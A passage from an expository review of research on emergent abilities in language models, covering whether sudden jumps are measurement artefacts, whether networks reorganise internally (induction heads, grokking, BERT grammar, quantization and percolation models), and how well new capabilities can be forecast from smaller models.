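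| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score over many runs | One possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A laboratory that trained one model of each size would have a 71% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%. Another laboratory using the same method might see the jump at a different size. In about 25% of cases, a larger model would do worse than a smaller one.

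If the argument about metrics is right, scores should bunch together, rather than split into two groups, once the metric registers partial progress. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on the token in each answer to which the model gave the lowest probability, and averaged it over the test. They used the worst token instead of the average because a single mistake makes a sum wrong, and averaging over 40 digits would hide it. This measure changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but the runs still formed two groups.

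Some runs succeeded and others failed at the same model size, which also conflicts with the idea of a single critical scale that separates sizes where every run fails from sizes where every run succeeds. There was still a minimum size below which no run learned the method. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers or, in a separate series of six-layer models, at two attention heads per layer (heads are parts of a layer that work in parallel). This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained only one model of each size would probably have overestimated it.

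The same approach may explain why performance sometimes gets worse before it gets better, which Jason Wei had raised as an objection to the 2023 formula. On a counting task, the average score fell and then rose as Zhao and colleagues widened the network. Among runs that scored over 50%, the average kept rising, so the overall average fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

### From synthetic tasks to language

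Adding 40-digit numbers is unlike most uses of language models, so Zhao and colleagues also tried MMLU. They could not afford to train large models from scratch dozens of times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

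They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all the smaller models scored close to zero. At a 10% share, some stayed near zero while others scored 25% or more, and above a 20% share, all of them scored around 25% or better. The larger model consistently scored that well at a 10% share. At that share, the distribution of the smaller model's loss on MMLU questions still had more than one peak across runs, while the distribution of its loss on the training text had only one. Two runs with similar loss on ordinary text can therefore differ in ability, which limits what can be learned from a curve based on three long runs, like that of Du and colleagues.

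However, a score near zero is worse than guessing and means that the model did not produce a valid option, whereas a model that scores 25% answered in the right form but may have known nothing. The two groups differed mainly in whether the model had relearned the format of a multiple-choice test. This difference is real and discrete, but less impressive than suddenly acquiring knowledge of law or chemistry.

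A grammar experiment gives a clearer example of two groups of models that learned different things. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two possible rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main one. The first rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the second gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, which suggests that they applied neither consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. These two groups of six-layer models remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

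Berti and colleagues describe a related result by Gu and others, who trained models on a large body of web text mixed with invented biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed sharply at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies in the data, even when measured by loss on text held back from training. Sharp changes with scale can therefore remain under a continuous metric, at least for facts designed for the experiment.

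### Tasks that jump even with partial credit

Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which performance jumped under metrics that give partial credit:

- modified arithmetic
- naming chemical elements
- translating French into English
- converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling

The translation case is from Steinhardt's essay. The others are the three written tasks in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* whose jumps remained under all of BIG-bench's metrics. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference answer, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge similarity.

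A metric can give partial credit and still exaggerate a change. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences. If each word of a translation is right independently with probability p, these shares are p, p², p³ and p⁴, and the score is about p^2.5. GPT-3's rise from 5 to 25 would then require p to rise from about 0.30 to 0.57. That is a substantial improvement for a fourfold increase in size, but p less than doubles while the score increases fivefold.

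Word-based metrics are even less informative for arithmetic and chemical elements, where the answer is usually one number or word. That leaves the phonetic task as the strongest case of the four, because LaMDA's loss on it also has a kink.

The survey's objections to the 2023 paper are also mixed. Berti and colleagues point out that the paper's charts of GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy with extra test questions use a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 10% to 100% looks the same size as one from 0.1% to 1%, so a smooth line may still include a large practical change. They also think that requiring a breakthroughness above 100 for a task to count as emergent is too strict, and suggest that breakthroughness scores from 20 to 100 might qualify. But their own example of a jump, with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has a breakthroughness of only 8.5 and would fail even their looser test,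 which is better evidence that the measure is weak than of how many jumps are real.

### Many abilities or one

Lu and others argued in 2024 that researchers had counted a single ability many times. Most of the 2022 tests included worked examples in the prompt, and the ability to learn from such examples (in-context learning) helps a model on many tasks. According to the survey, Lu and others tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of them. The two exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test on the grammar of nonsense words.

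If this is right, dozens of emergent tasks may reflect one general skill that becomes useful on different tasks at different model sizes, and they are not independent confirmations of the novelty claim. But Hu and colleagues found acceleration on tasks designed specifically to test in-context learning, so the single ability behind many of the jumps may itself improve faster than the formula allows.

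Berti and colleagues doubt that the finding applies to recent models, which do well on difficult mathematics and science tests. These models are more capable than the ones Lu and others tested, but they also had much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Their success therefore doesn't show that scale alone produced the improvement.

### Where the surviving cases come from

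Measurement explains well the flat scores on emoji films, dates and short programs, where repeated sampling revealed steady progress. It also explains much of the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, but not how quickly the larger models improved. It does not explain the flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval, the split of runs into two groups on addition and grammar, or the bend in LaMDA's loss on phonetic symbols.

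Most of the evidence for jumps that remain under continuous metrics comes from small or artificial settings. The models in the repeated-sampling experiments had at most 2.4 billion parameters, and the transformers trained on counting and addition each fit on a single graphics processor. These experiments show that abrupt changes in neural networks can be more than an effect of scoring, but they don't establish how common such changes are in models the size of GPT-3 or PaLM.

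The results on MMLU and C-Eval are the main exception, since they involve real exam questions and a model with 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues also tested their models on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, and scores there improved from the start. They suggest that MMLU has a threshold because its questions are harder. This seems more plausible than explaining the results by the multiple-choice format, as in the Qwen experiment, although they did not test it by varying difficulty alone.

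It is also unknown whether the threshold would move if the 32-billion-parameter model were retrained with another seed. Training it once took 20 days on 2,048 graphics processors, so 80 runs, as many as Zhao and colleagues did, would take more than four years on the same hardware.

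## Whether networks reorganise internally when abilities appear

A jump that remains under a continuous metric could have several causes. The network might switch from one method to another, or slowly improve a new method until it outweighs an old one. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities by scores alone, so some have looked inside networks to find which parts produce an answer and when those parts form.

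Most of this work compares a single network at different points in training, whereas the 2022 reports compared finished models of different sizes. A small network and a large one might both reorganise during training and end up organised in the same way, so a transition during training does not show that larger models are organised differently from smaller ones.

### Induction heads

The best-studied internal change gives a language model the simple skill of continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers over the course of training and focused on heads that complete the pattern A B … A with B.

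Suppose a model splits the surname "Dursley" into "Durs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once. The first head in the circuit adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the record at "ley" is "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, a second head, called an induction head, finds the token whose record matches "Durs" and makes that token, "ley", more probable as the next one. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence. It normally requires at least two layers because the second head uses the output of the first.

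Olsson and colleagues measured how much models learn from context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose to roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed. The later token's advantage in probability therefore rose from a factor of at most 1.16 to about 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a small bump there. For large models, the window covered only 1–2% of training.

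Loss is a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring cannot explain this change. Olsson and colleagues also found evidence that induction heads caused the improvement. They altered the architecture so that a head could match on a blend of each token and the one before it, which lets one layer do what normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models learned from context for the first time, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning.

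The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational, and some of it comes from only 15 points in training. Olsson and colleagues also suggested that both changes might have a common cause. For example, a model might learn at that moment to combine the work of different layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together.

It is also unclear whether the individual heads change abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes controlled experiments by Singh and others in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually. Together, their contributions produced a sharp change in the network as a whole. The timing also depends on the training set-up. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the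 heads form more slowly when contexts are longer.

Induction heads therefore support the claim that networks reorganise during training, but give little support to the claim that they reorganise with size. The final difference was about 0.4 nats in models of many sizes with more than one layer. Olsson and colleagues argued from this and other similarities that small and large models probably use the same mechanism. If they are right, this part of the network does not reorganise as models grow.

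However, the constant score could hide some differences, because larger models already predict the 50th token better, and improving on a better prediction by the same amount may require extra mechanisms. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2025 finding by Yin and Steinhardt that some induction heads later turn into a different kind of head, which contributes more when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

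### Grokking in modular addition

Grokking, the delayed success on new examples that Steinhardt cited in his forecast, gives a more complete view of an internal change. Alethea Power and others reported it in small transformers in 2022. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues, including Steinhardt, worked out what one such network was doing.

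Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested the model on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

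The trained network turned each number into an angle and added the angles. If its inputs are a and b, it gives each candidate answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is the frequency, the number of times the angle goes around the circle as a number runs from 0 to 113. Each term reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

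If the network used only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five terms have equal weight, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one. Nanda and colleagues found that performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies from the network's output and improved when they removed everything else.

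They then used these frequencies to examine earlier copies of the network. Restricted loss, measured with only the five frequencies kept, shows how well the new method works by itself. Excluded loss, measured with those frequencies removed, shows how well the network still answers the training questions without it.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
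| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network was building the general method for about 8,000 epochs before its answers to new questions improved. During this time it still relied partly on memorised answers, which didn't help on new pairs. Its answers improved suddenly when training removed the memorised part. Training removed it because it included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than memorisation did.

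The loss on new pairs is a continuous metric, and it stayed flat and then dropped. The network did reorganise, replacing stored answers with an algorithm, but it did so mostly gradually. The change was faster in the last stage, cleanup, when the size of the weights fell sharply. A jump in a continuous metric therefore doesn't prove that the network changed equally abruptly inside.

Grokking also depends on experimental conditions. With enough training data, performance on training examples and new ones improved together, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively on narrow artificial tasks, and that nobody has shown that quantitative findings about it carry over to large-scale language training.

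Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they needed to understand the finished network before they could define their measures. A later theory did better on prediction. Barez and colleagues report that in 2023 Varma and others explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, and used this account to predict two new effects, which their experiments confirmed. A network that had grokked could lose the ability again, and a network's delayed improvement could stop short of perfect accuracy. These predictions came from analysing the network's parts and how they compete.

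### The grammar transition in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a transition in BERT, a network that learns by filling in missing words, when they trained it on books and English Wikipedia. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatical relations. In "The old clock on the wall stopped", one head might connect "old" to "clock" and another "clock" to "stopped". The researchers measured how often the strongest attention links matched the links in a grammatical analysis of the sentence.

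This score rose sharply at around 20,000 training steps, during a steep drop in the loss. The model's grammatical ability improved later in the same drop, which was over by about 30,000 steps. The researchers measured this ability with pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and counted the model as correct when it assigned a higher probability to the acceptable sentence. The two changes came in the same order in all three training runs, and the transitions still appeared with continuous metrics.

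The study's definition of a transition is less convincing than its curves. Chen and colleagues placed each transition where a curve's slope increased most, but almost any curve has such a point, even one that bends very gently. The method is useful for dating a visibly abrupt change, but it can't establish that the change is abrupt.

To test whether the internal change was necessary, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

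total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages such attention, and a negative one encourages it. When the researchers discouraged it throughout training, the model never developed the more complex grammatical abilities. This supports the idea that the abilities depended on the internal structure, although the penalty may also have harmed the model more generally. Grammatically related words are often the most useful clues to a missing word, so a model that attends less to them loses information.

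Encouraging the structure throughout training gave an early advantage but a worse model later. Discouraging it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues concluded that the grammatical strategy competes with another useful one. The structure helps to explain when grammatical ability appears within a training run, but across runs with different random seeds, they found no correlation between its strength and the model's abilities.

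In BERT, as in modular addition, the internal change began before the model's behaviour changed. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model formed circuits for recalling facts while its factual knowledge seemed to have stopped improving. Someone who looked only at test results would date all three internal changes too late.

### Skills learned one at a time

These studies explain particular abilities, whereas *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general explanation of how abilities could improve abruptly while the loss curve stays smooth. It suggested that a network learns many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. In this model, the network learns the most useful quanta first, and a larger network has room for more of them.

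In the basic model, each prediction depends on one quantum, and the frequency with which quanta are needed follows a power law. The share of predictions that need the kth quantum is

p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α + 1)

where α is a constant and dividing by ζ(α + 1) makes the shares add up to 1. If a quantum reduces the loss from b to a on the predictions that need it, a network with the first n quanta has an average loss of approximately

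L(n) = a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α + 1))

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network. The loss minus a then falls as a power law in network size, with exponent α.

Suppose α is 0.083, each quantum takes up a million parameters, and learning one reduces the loss from 4 nats to 0 on the predictions that need it. The 800th quantum is then needed for about one prediction in 17,600.

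| Parameters | Quanta learned | Average loss (nats) | Loss on predictions that need the 800th quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 500 | 2.28 | 4 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 billion | 2,000 | 2.03 | 0 |

Learning the 800th quantum reduces the average loss by about 0.0002 nats, too little to notice on the overall loss curve. But a benchmark of questions that need this quantum would show a jump from complete failure to complete success.

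Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of 1s, and some subtasks were much more common than others. The average loss fell smoothly as a power law, while networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency. This happened both during training and as networks grew, making the experiment one of the few to cover both kinds of transition. But they designed the data to have separate skills with power-law frequencies, so the experiment shows that the explanation can work, not that it applies to language.

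The results for real text were mixed. On the Pythia family of language models, loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the first six sizes, but the seventh did not fit the trend. Loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, as the basic theory predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggested that these tokens depend on several quanta. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because varying the number of quanta can account for both sharp and smooth curves. A stronger test would identify the quanta independently. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this by grouping predictions that affect the network's parameters in similar ways, and tentatively found frequencies that roughly followed the expected power law.

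The model also predicts that if the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1). Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. Fitted exponents depend on how researchers train their models, so this mismatch doesn't rule out the theory, but it counts against its simplest version.

Larger bodies of text provide some evidence of discrete learning. According to Barez and colleagues, Chang and others followed a million tokens through five training runs in 2024 and found sudden changes in loss that recurred at consistent points. But these changes occurred during training, not between model sizes. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) develops a broader theory that appears to include Michaud and colleagues' model as a special case. It suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and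 in parallel instead of finishing one before starting the next.

The quantization model explains a jump by finding the part responsible for it, a method that is insufficient under the complex-systems framing. The parts here are skills rather than individual units, so the model does not show that anyone could deduce a network's behaviour from its parameters. But if the model is right, the average loss is a weighted sum of the losses on separate skills, and no collective effect between skills is necessary. The model does not explain why a network learns a single skill abruptly, because abrupt learning is one of its assumptions.

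### Links that join up

Percolation theory offers an explanation in which the parts matter collectively. It studies when scattered links join into a single large cluster, as in a random graph. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana and others apply the theory to transformers trained on a formal language, an artificial language with exact rules. In their account, an ability appears when the links a network has learned join into such a cluster.

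A simple case shows what kind of threshold percolation implies. Suppose that a network learns which properties go with which objects, and that each fact it learns links one object to one property at random. With 400 objects and 100 properties, 200 facts give each object an average of half a link and each property an average of two. Moving from an object to its properties and on to their other objects therefore leads to 0.5 × 2 = 1 new object on average, which is the critical value. In general, the threshold is

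number of links = √(number of objects × number of properties)

When the network has learned fewer than 200 facts, those facts link objects only into small, separate groups. Above 200, a growing share of the objects belongs to one cluster, and the network could in principle use facts about some of them to predict facts about the rest. This threshold is only 0.5% of the 40,000 possible facts.

The square-root relationship makes the idea testable. If the number of objects rises from 400 to 1,600, the threshold should double from 200 to 400 facts. The claim that abilities appear suddenly does not by itself imply this doubling, so observing it would be much better evidence for percolation than a jump alone.

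Percolation is closer to the complex-systems framing than the quantization model, because the value of a link depends on the other links. But the control parameter is the number of links learned, not the number of parameters, so a larger network would cross the threshold earlier only if it learned more links from the same data. The links describe what the network has learned, so showing that its internal organisation changes at the threshold would require separate evidence from inside the network.

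### Looking for transitions without a task

All these studies began with an ability that researchers had already chosen. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, tried to detect transitions without scoring a task. They sampled text from a model before and after a change, such as further training, and measured how well an ideal observer could tell whether a sample came from before or after the change. Their main measure is 0 if the two sets of outputs are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. For example, the measure is 0.64 if a model answers "True" 90% of the time before a change and 10% after, but 0.04 if the figures are 60% and 40%.

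In a simple trial, researchers asked models whether various numbers were larger than 42. A version of Mistral tuned to follow instructions changed its answers sharply at 42, as it should. The models without this tuning showed no change there.

A sharp transition can also have an uninteresting cause. When Arnold and colleagues prompted models with a bare number, the outputs of all the Pythia models changed abruptly between the numbers 2020 and 2021. This is probably because Pythia represents numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two.

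Arnold and colleagues also varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. They found a peak between sensible and random text that looked like a phase transition. But a basic model that picks words only by their overall frequency showed a similar peak. The peak can therefore occur without any interaction between words, whereas the complex-systems framing relies on interaction.

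A comparison of copies of a Pythia model saved during training found that the outputs changed most at the very beginning. On short prompts, the amount of change also peaked clearly near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps. The weights in some layers changed quickly at about the same times, which might suggest that the network was reorganising. However, at each peak the outputs changed at a single saved copy and then returned almost to what they had been, whereas a lasting reorganisation would leave the model's behaviour different afterwards. Averaging over more copies removed most of this effect, but one peak near 80,000 steps remained.

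The method avoids arbitrary scoring rules, but researchers still have to choose the prompts and the number of copies to compare. It also detects any change in what a model writes, whether or not the model has improved at anything.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a transition early in training that was not visible in the loss. The study trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and the transition appeared in measures such as word length and the number of correctly spelled words. The study presents these measures as a response to the 2023 critique, but a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. The count of correct words could therefore jump even if accuracy on each letter improves gradually, as exact match can. This explanation applies less directly to the other measures.

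### Comparing the insides of different models

To test whether networks reorganise as they get larger, researchers would need to find the mechanism behind an ability in a large model and check whether smaller models of the same family have a weaker version of it. Research on induction heads comes closest to such a test, and it suggests that models with more than one layer share a mechanism. The grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests the opposite, since most three-layer models followed neither rule consistently, while six-layer models usually followed one consistently. But that difference is in the models' answers, and the smaller models could still contain a weak version of either rule.

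The claim also needs a clearer definition of reorganisation. Barez and colleagues report that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same. If different heads take over the same calculation, whether the network has reorganised depends on whether the term refers to its components or its algorithm. Modular addition is an easier case because the network changed its method, from memorising answers to calculating them.

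For most of the abilities reported in 2022, nobody has identified the mechanism in enough detail to make such a comparison. Barez and colleagues accept that some sharp transitions are not artefacts of the metric, but consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a network's mechanisms.

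## Whether new abilities could be forecast from smaller models

Since 2023, several groups have tested the claim that emergent abilities can't be foreseen. They used smaller models to forecast what larger ones would do. The forecasts did best on tasks where the smaller models already succeeded occasionally. Where those models scored zero, forecasters had to find another way to measure how close they were to succeeding.

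### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss on a body of internal code, using models trained with at most a 10,000th of the compute. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, and registered these predictions before training ended.

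The HumanEval forecast relied on the formula

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are fitted constants, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. This has the same form as the 2023 formula for exact match, with compute in place of parameters. Suppose the typical pass rate (the geometric mean) is 1% for a model with a 10,000th of the compute and 5% for one with a thousandth. The negative logarithms are 4.61 and 3.00, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the figure by 0.65. Three more tenfold increases bring it to 0.82, which is a pass rate of 44%. Someone who had seen only the 1% and the 5% might be surprised by 44%, but the formula gets there without a break.

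OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It described the other forecasts as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI made these forecasts in advance, and they concerned something people care about, so they refute the claim that all abilities are unforeseeable. But OpenAI could fit the formula only to problems that the smaller models solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out 15 problems, the ones on which GPT-4 was most likely to do something its predecessors could not. The forecasts show that OpenAI could predict how quickly an existing ability would improve, which is easier than predicting the arrival of a new one.

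OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In a test called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision when the outcome suggests the opposite. For example, someone who risks $900 for a 10% chance of winning $5 has decided badly, even if she wins. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

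### Why predicting the loss is not enough

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained why multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast than they look. Three of these researchers had also written the 2023 critique.

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. To calculate accuracy, researchers first discard every token except the available answer options and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This rescaling makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too.

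Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it splits the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss is the same in both cases.

This can make a score fall and rise again while the loss steadily improves. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Model | Correct option | Tempting wrong option | Each other wrong option | Loss (nats) | Accuracy | Brier score after rescaling |
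|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.22 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.26 |

The small model gives most of its probability to tokens that are not answer options, but among the options it gives slightly more to the right answer. The medium model has learned to choose among the options, but it gives more probability to a plausible wrong one. Someone who predicted all three losses perfectly would still not know that the medium model would get the question wrong. The Brier score, which the 2023 critique had used to smooth out jumps, also gets worse and then better.

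Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated the correlation between each question's score and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. After rescaling, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

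The drop after rescaling is more informative than the last one because the rescaled probability, unlike accuracy, is continuous. For any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. These fluctuations do not reliably cancel out over many questions, because the model gets a question wrong whenever any single wrong option has a higher probability than the correct one.

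On this account, multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even if the network undergoes no phase transition or reorganisation, because they depend partly on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the forecaster doesn't have. In principle, one could forecast these probabilities for each question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, which gives some hope for this approach, but the researchers left open whether such forecasts would be accurate.

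### How often a trend can be extended

To see how common predictable tasks are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or rose suddenly, as with an emergent ability.

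Breakthroughs are only one of these five groups, so the remaining 61% should not all be counted as emergent. A longer test may be enough to smooth a noisy curve. The breakthrough tasks also followed a pattern, which an S-shaped curve described better than a straight line. Such a curve is hard to extend from its flat lower end, but a forecaster with enough data may manage it.

Results on the same task could also differ between research groups. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The two groups used different model architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, while the other found one among its more varied models. A failure to forecast an ability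 may therefore reflect how researchers measured it.

Poorly trained small models are another possible cause. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) varied hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. It found no scaling law for loss when it tried only four combinations at each model size, but it found an accurate one with 256, even from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. Few groups search this thoroughly. The paper also warned that small errors in the loss compound in extrapolation, and it accepted that capabilities are often unpredictable.

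Newer methods reduce the average error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts benchmark scores from a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, which an overall average would hide. Over 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% less than the usual S-shaped formula's. However, a low mean error can hide a failure to predict a sudden jump in ability. If a forecaster were off by 1 point on each of 65 tasks and missed a jump of 66 points on the last, the mean error would still be 1.98.

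A similar caution applies to combined scores, which can rise smoothly while their components jump at different points. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a forecast fitted to training runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The researchers then tested the forecast properly by training a model with eight times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Its score on CORE, a combination of several benchmarks, landed on the predicted curve.

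### Predicting one test from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled the gaps between model sizes by combining 77 models from 21 families. Three summary measures captured about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself. Within a family, each measure S rose in line with the logarithm of compute:

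S = θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. If two families both have θ = 1, using logarithms to base 10, and ν is 0.5 higher in the second, the second reaches any given level of S with about a third of the compute the first needs. This would explain why the thresholds reported in 2022 varied so much, since the families had turned compute into ability at different rates.

Ruan and colleagues then modelled performance on a further task as an S-shaped function of these measures. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and used the curves to predict the scores of 30 others. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The forecasts were often accurate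 even when the models used to fit the curves scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts based on compute alone were much less accurate.

For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to cut the compute limit to a quarter, because too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas remained accurate on the four emergent tasks. In a separate test, they used the scores of weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

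Models improved on the supposedly emergent tasks at a predictable point as their ordinary benchmark scores rose, so these abilities did not appear independently of the models' other abilities. However, the method needs the new model's benchmark scores, which aren't available until the model exists. To forecast an ability before training, forecasters must first predict the summary measures from compute, which adds another source of error. The method also can't go far wrong about abilities that resemble the benchmarks, so its success on them is weak evidence that it can forecast less similar abilities.

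### Helping the smaller models

The unforeseeability claim is most plausible when every existing model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tackled this case directly. Finetuning is further training on examples of a particular task, and it lets weaker models do tasks that they can't do from a prompt. The researchers described the score as

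score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss on ordinary text, B is the score for guessing and A sets how steeply the score rises. E is the emergence point, the loss at which the score begins to rise. The more examples the researchers used for finetuning, the earlier in a model's development the emergence point came. They fitted a curve to this shift and followed it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

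They fitted their curves to partly trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, which still scored at or near chance, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted emergence point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. To see how early they could have made the forecast, they removed the copies with more training. The forecasts worked with 4.3 times less compute than emergence required on MMLU, 3.9 times less on the GSM8K word problems, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement), and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

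An error of 0.1 nats is larger than it sounds. By Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent, reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much compute. On two of the four benchmarks, a forecast could be off by more than the lead and still count as a success, although many of the errors were well below the limit.

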